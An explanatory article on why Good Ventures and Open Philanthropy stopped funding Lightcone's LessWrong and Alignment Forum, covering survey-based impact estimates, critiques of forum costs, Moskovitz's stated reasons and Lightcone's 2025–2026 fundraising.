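Open Philanthropy's staff seem to have valued LessWrong and the Alignment Forum mainly because people doing promising work on catastrophic risks often credited the sites with helping them. The grants stopped because Good Ventures, which supplied most of Open Philanthropy's money, decided in 2024 to leave this area. The staff had not yet decided whether to renew. The best source on both points is Eli Rose, an Open Philanthropy grantmaker who had worked on several of the Lightcone grants and explained his thinking in a comment on Habryka's 2024 appeal.

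### The two surveys

Open Philanthropy ran invite-only surveys that about 200 people answered in 2020 and about 350 in 2023. It tried to reach many of the people it thought were doing the most promising work on global catastrophic risks, especially those who might recently have been influenced in important ways. Respondents reported which organisations, people and programmes had brought them into the field or made them more effective.

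For 2020 the staff used the answers to make a rough estimate of how many dollars each organisation had spent per "impact point", giving more weight to respondents whose work they expected to do more good. A lower figure means more impact per dollar.

| Organisation | Dollars per weighted impact point, 2020 |
|---|---|
| SPARC (summer programme) | $9 |
| LessWrong | $46 |
| 80,000 Hours (career advice) | $88 |
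| CEA and the EA Forum | $223 |
| CFAR | $273 |

LessWrong's price was about half that of 80,000 Hours and a sixth of CFAR's. SPARC looks so cheap partly because volunteers do most of its work and the estimate leaves out the value of their time. The list is also short. Open Philanthropy chose organisations partly by how easily it could get their budgets, and Habryka removed one that had ranked below LessWrong because it asked to be left out. The survey came before the grants of 2021 to 2023 and could have influenced them, but Habryka noted that such estimates were only one of many inputs.

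In 2023 respondents went through a long list of influences and chose their top four. Open Philanthropy gave Habryka the counts, rounded to the nearest five. 80,000 Hours had 125 mentions, university groups 90, effective altruism conferences 70, and Open Philanthropy itself 60. Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing had 45, the rest of LessWrong 40, and Lightcone's other work 15. If all 350 respondents answered, about one in nine put LessWrong, excluding Yudkowsky's writing, in their top four.

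### Mentions per million dollars

Habryka divided these counts by rough budgets for the period the survey covered, 2020 to early 2023, which he called an abuse of numbers. His figures are slightly inconsistent, since they imply a period of about 3.25 years for 80,000 Hours and the conferences but about 3.5 years for Lightcone and the university groups. The last column below uses 3.25 years for every row.

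| Project | Mentions | Habryka's estimate of annual budget | Mentions per $1 million, Habryka | Mentions per $1 million, same period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightcone, including LessWrong | 55 | $2.3 million | 6.8 | 7.4 |
| 80,000 Hours | 125 | $6 million | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| University groups | 90 | $5 million | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| Effective altruism conferences | 70 | $6 million | 3.6 | 3.6 |

The correction increases Lightcone's lead over 80,000 Hours from 6% to 15%, but the lead would disappear if Lightcone had spent $2.64 million a year instead of $2.3 million. The spending figure for university groups is even less certain. Habryka started from one grant of about $6 million over a little more than two years, then guessed a higher total to allow for other grants. If the groups had spent $3 million a year, they would have 9.2 mentions per million dollars and rank first.

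Lightcone's 55 mentions may also count some people twice, since a respondent could choose both LessWrong and Lightcone's other work. If all 15 people who named the other work also named LessWrong, the total would represent only 40 people, which would put Lightcone just below the university groups. The numbers support Habryka's conclusion that Lightcone is competitive with the best projects by this narrow method, but that the case for ranking it first is unstable.

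### What Rose made of the evidence

Rose thought the method broadly made sense but stressed that it was rough. He believed LessWrong and the Alignment Forum had been "strongly positive" for AI safety and would probably remain so into the medium term. He thought common sense also supported this view, because the two sites were the main place on the public internet for detailed discussion of AI safety research agendas, and he increasingly saw mainstream news articles link to them.

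He did not feel indebted to LessWrong, had historically felt less in tune with its "vibes", and did not remember using it much when he was learning about AI safety. That makes his praise more credible than a regular user's would be, although he was also judging grants he had helped to make.

Rose saw two large gaps in the surveys. Open Philanthropy had chosen respondents who were already doing work it liked, so the sample favoured people whom influences such as LessWrong had helped. It would probably never have invited someone whom LessWrong had put off the field. The surveys included questions about harm, but Rose doubted that they measured it well. He also thought a reasonable person could accept that important discussions happened on LessWrong and still wish they happened somewhere else.

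One reader of the appeal held roughly that view. He argued that LessWrong had drawn writers and commenters away from independent blogs, and that its voting system encouraged groupthink. Another reader checked the first claim against comment counts on the blog of Zvi Mowshowitz, a prominent writer in the community. The blog received 284 comments on 21 posts in early 2017, before LessWrong relaunched. A series of 17 posts in 2020 drew 259 comments on the blog and another 349 on LessWrong. The blog therefore still drew many comments after the relaunch, but this is only one popular blogger, and the counts don't measure groupthink.

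The other gap, which matters more to a funder, is that the surveys measure what a project achieved with all its past money, not what the next dollar will add. Users write most of what appears on LessWrong, and much of it would presumably appear with a smaller staff. Rose guessed that the returns to extra money fell off more steeply there than at many other grantees, perhaps by a factor of 3 to 10, which he called "a very made-up number". Applying that factor to the 2020 estimate would raise LessWrong's cost per point from $46 to between $138 and $460. That is worse than 80,000 Hours at $88, and at the upper end worse than CFAR.

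Rose saw reasons both for and against funding. Lightcone's staff were stretched and had taken large pay cuts, and he thought careful interface design could improve online discussion. But he was sceptical of some of the projects on Habryka's wish list. He had no strong view on the merits of Lightcone's other current work, including Lighthaven.

### Could the same money have done more?

Several readers thought a web forum should cost far less. One worked from Habryka's graphs, which seemed to show about 4,000 users a month, and discounted half of them as unlikely to pay. He concluded that Lightcone wanted about $1,000 per person per year, or $2 million in total. Habryka replied that the graphs showed averages of weekly figures for logged-in users only. Around 10,000 people logged in each month and about 230,000 visited. Even if the whole $2 million went to the forum, that would be $200 a year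 per logged-in user or about $9 per visitor. The reader gave $200 anyway, because he thought the forum was very plausibly the best on the web.

Servers are a small part of the cost. In the thread *Where did/does Lightcone get the money to run?*, a commenter doubted that they cost more than tens of thousands of dollars a year. Habryka's 2025 budget included $120,000 for hosting and software, less than a tenth of the amount for core staff. The dispute is therefore about how many people a forum needs and what to pay them. Mikhail Samin, a former donor, argued in 2025 that volunteers and engineers in cheaper countries could keep the site running and add features for much less, though he said he might be wrong.

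Habryka had already answered versions of both points in 2024. On pay, he said that salaries, already well below industry rates, had been halved on average for the previous six to eight months. He had given up his own salary and donated about $300,000. On staffing, he predicted that LessWrong would die slowly over three or four years if development slowed greatly. He argued that the old site still had moderators and bug fixes but missed the move to mobile phones and declined. The comparison is imperfect because the old site had also lost its best-known writers.

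The offices drew a different objection, that the money could support more work elsewhere. A commenter on the announcement of their closure put their cost at $185,000 a month and assumed that 30 people worked there full time. He estimated that each would lose perhaps a third of their output without the office, so the money bought ten extra person-months of work each month. He argued that in Europe the same sum could pay for the salaries, housing and office space of 50 people who would otherwise not be doing such work at all.

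Someone, probably Ben Pace, replied that it is easy to find 50 people who will accept free money but hard to get them to do specific, difficult things. For example, SERI MATS trainees had been encouraged to write good LessWrong posts, but only a few had written great ones. Free office space was worth paying for only for teams already doing good work.

The commenter's arithmetic was also somewhat unfair to the offices. His figure of $185,000 a month is close to what Lightcone spent on the offices and its rented housing combined. The offices alone cost about $117,000 a month, which would support about 32 people in Europe at his prices. His figure of 30 full-time workers may also be low, since more than 100 people had long-term access. His comparison still favours Europe if new recruits are about as productive as the people in Berkeley, but the person who replied to him denied that they are.

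### Why Good Ventures left

In June 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would leave "a handful of sub-causes", which made up less than 5% of its yearly grantmaking. It had expanded quickly, and each new cause took more of its leaders' time and energy than they had planned. They now wanted fewer strategies, which they felt more committed to and had time to engage with. Good Ventures said that it had made the decision itself, not Open Philanthropy's staff, and that the decision did not reflect the value of the grantees' work. It added that it was very likely passing up significant opportunities to do good.

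Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, shared the news on the EA Forum in *An update from Good Ventures* (2024). He apologised to the affected grantees and warned that relying so heavily on one funder was a structural risk, especially for work on catastrophic risks. The forum post *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?* pointed out that neither funder had published a list of the causes or organisations it was dropping. The evidence that Lightcone was among them comes from Habryka, who wrote that Good Ventures would no longer accept recommendations to fund it, and from Rose, who wrote that Good Ventures had left "this broad space".

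Habryka thinks the main cause was reputation. In the comments on Berger's post, he called the talk of limited capacity a euphemism. He guessed that Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna did not think the abandoned work was valuable, or feared that it would damage their public image. He also described the change as a blacklist. He later wrote that Open Philanthropy could not use Good Ventures' money for a group that did almost any "rationality community building", even if that was a small part of its work and the case for the rest was strong.

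He repeated the charge in the podcast episode *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*, where he said Moskovitz had grown more concerned about reputation between mid-2023 and early 2024. He said projects now had to be obviously safe for the funder's reputation, because Open Philanthropy's staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. The hosts, Elizabeth Van Nostrand and a colleague, warned listeners that the episode was fairly one-sided.

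Moskovitz replied to Habryka in the 2024 thread that he believed the abandoned areas were all valuable in expectation. At first he called Habryka's point about reputation "basically right", though he thought the costs fell on the whole effective altruism movement and not just on his family. He then withdrew that reply because he felt readers had misunderstood it. He wrote that "PR risk" was too narrow a description, because grants also used up his energy, attention and political influence, and he had less of those to spare than money.

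Moskovitz gave an example of how donors get blamed for what their grantees do. In 2019 his side made a grant to a group that later supported Chesa Boudin, San Francisco's controversial district attorney. Moskovitz had not voted for Boudin and the grant was for unrelated work, but people in the city still blamed him. He had once suggested paying an independent body to fund the stranger projects, but his team told him that critics would hold him responsible for those too.

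Moskovitz also had a more specific complaint about the rationalists, the community around LessWrong. They try to judge an idea separately from the other views of the person who holds it, a habit they call decoupling. He thought this had come to mean welcoming people with fringe views as long as they were right about one unpopular thing. He wrote that he could not control the norms a community chose but could control whether he "fuelled" them. He had tried to make narrower cuts first, but could not predict from a proposal which grants he would later regret, and he did not trust Open Philanthropy's judgement enough either. He concluded, "I don't want to be responsible for that community anymore", and added that this held even if supporting it seemed to do more good than harm.

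The two accounts overlap more than one would expect from the argument. Moskovitz described reputation as part of his reasoning, along with his dislike of the community's norms and his lack of trust in the people choosing the grants. Neither man says that Good Ventures had examined LessWrong's results and found them poor. Moskovitz told Habryka that many of Open Philanthropy's staff disagreed with Moskovitz, agreed with Habryka, and wanted to keep working with him. This supports Habryka's claim that most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety staff thought LessWrong was well worth funding.

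The staff's support might not have been enough to keep the grants going even if Good Ventures had stayed. Rose wrote that Good Ventures withdrew before Open Philanthropy had decided whether to continue funding Lightcone, or how much to give, and that he wasn't sure what it would have chosen. Given his doubts about the value of extra money, a smaller grant would not have been surprising.

The exit grant of October 2023 was an earlier and separate decision. Habryka wrote in June 2024 that he had last applied about 14 months before and that, after a six-month delay, Open Philanthropy told him it would not fund anything except LessWrong. He had the strong impression that its staff considered his work on SFF and Lightspeed Grants a waste of time and money, although he conceded that they were not crazy to leave such work to Jaan Tallinn. If his account is right, Open Philanthropy's own staff ended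 support for Lightcone's other projects in 2023, and Good Ventures ruled out support for LessWrong the following year.

### Funding since 2025

On 1 October 2025 Berger wrote that Good Ventures would again consider some of the areas it had left: work on whether AI systems could have moral status, more right-of-centre AI policy, and a few smaller fields. He did not mention the rationality community. Open Philanthropy, soon to become Coefficient Giving, was also working with more donors and wanted to hear about good projects even if they did not suit Good Ventures. That could give Lightcone another route to its recommendations, but Habryka wrote in December 2025 that Coefficient Giving still seemed to have "some kind of blacklist".

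Lightcone relied mostly on gifts from individuals in 2025. Its donors covered a net cost of $3.1 million, made up of about $1.7 million for LessWrong and other projects, a $400,000 shortfall at Lighthaven, and the $1 million interest payment postponed from 2024. SFF and the EA Infrastructure Fund, a smaller grant programme, also contributed. Habryka did not expect the Infrastructure Fund to give again, because its leadership was changing.

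He published his next appeal on LessWrong in December 2025, when Lightcone had less than a month's spending in the bank. He needed about $2 million to continue as before. With less than $1.4 million, he expected to close the organisation, sell Lighthaven and find another home for LessWrong's content. SFF offered to add 12.5% to the first $2.6 million of donations, up to a total of $325,000. Lightcone had applied for 25%, but Tallinn was still holding back half of its SFF money to recover his advance for the FTX settlement.

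Relying on individual donors also carries risks. One person who had given $100,000 the year before decided not to give again, partly because he was unenthusiastic about Lightcone's newer projects, while a couple doubled their earlier gift to $100,000. By June 2026, Lightcone Infrastructure's donation page, *Our 2026 Fundraiser*, showed $1,457,155. This was just above the level at which Habryka had said Lightcone would close and about $540,000 short of its goal. SFF was still the only large institution likely to help. According to the *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement*, it planned to give away $10 million to $20 million in its main track that year, with recommendations due in September.
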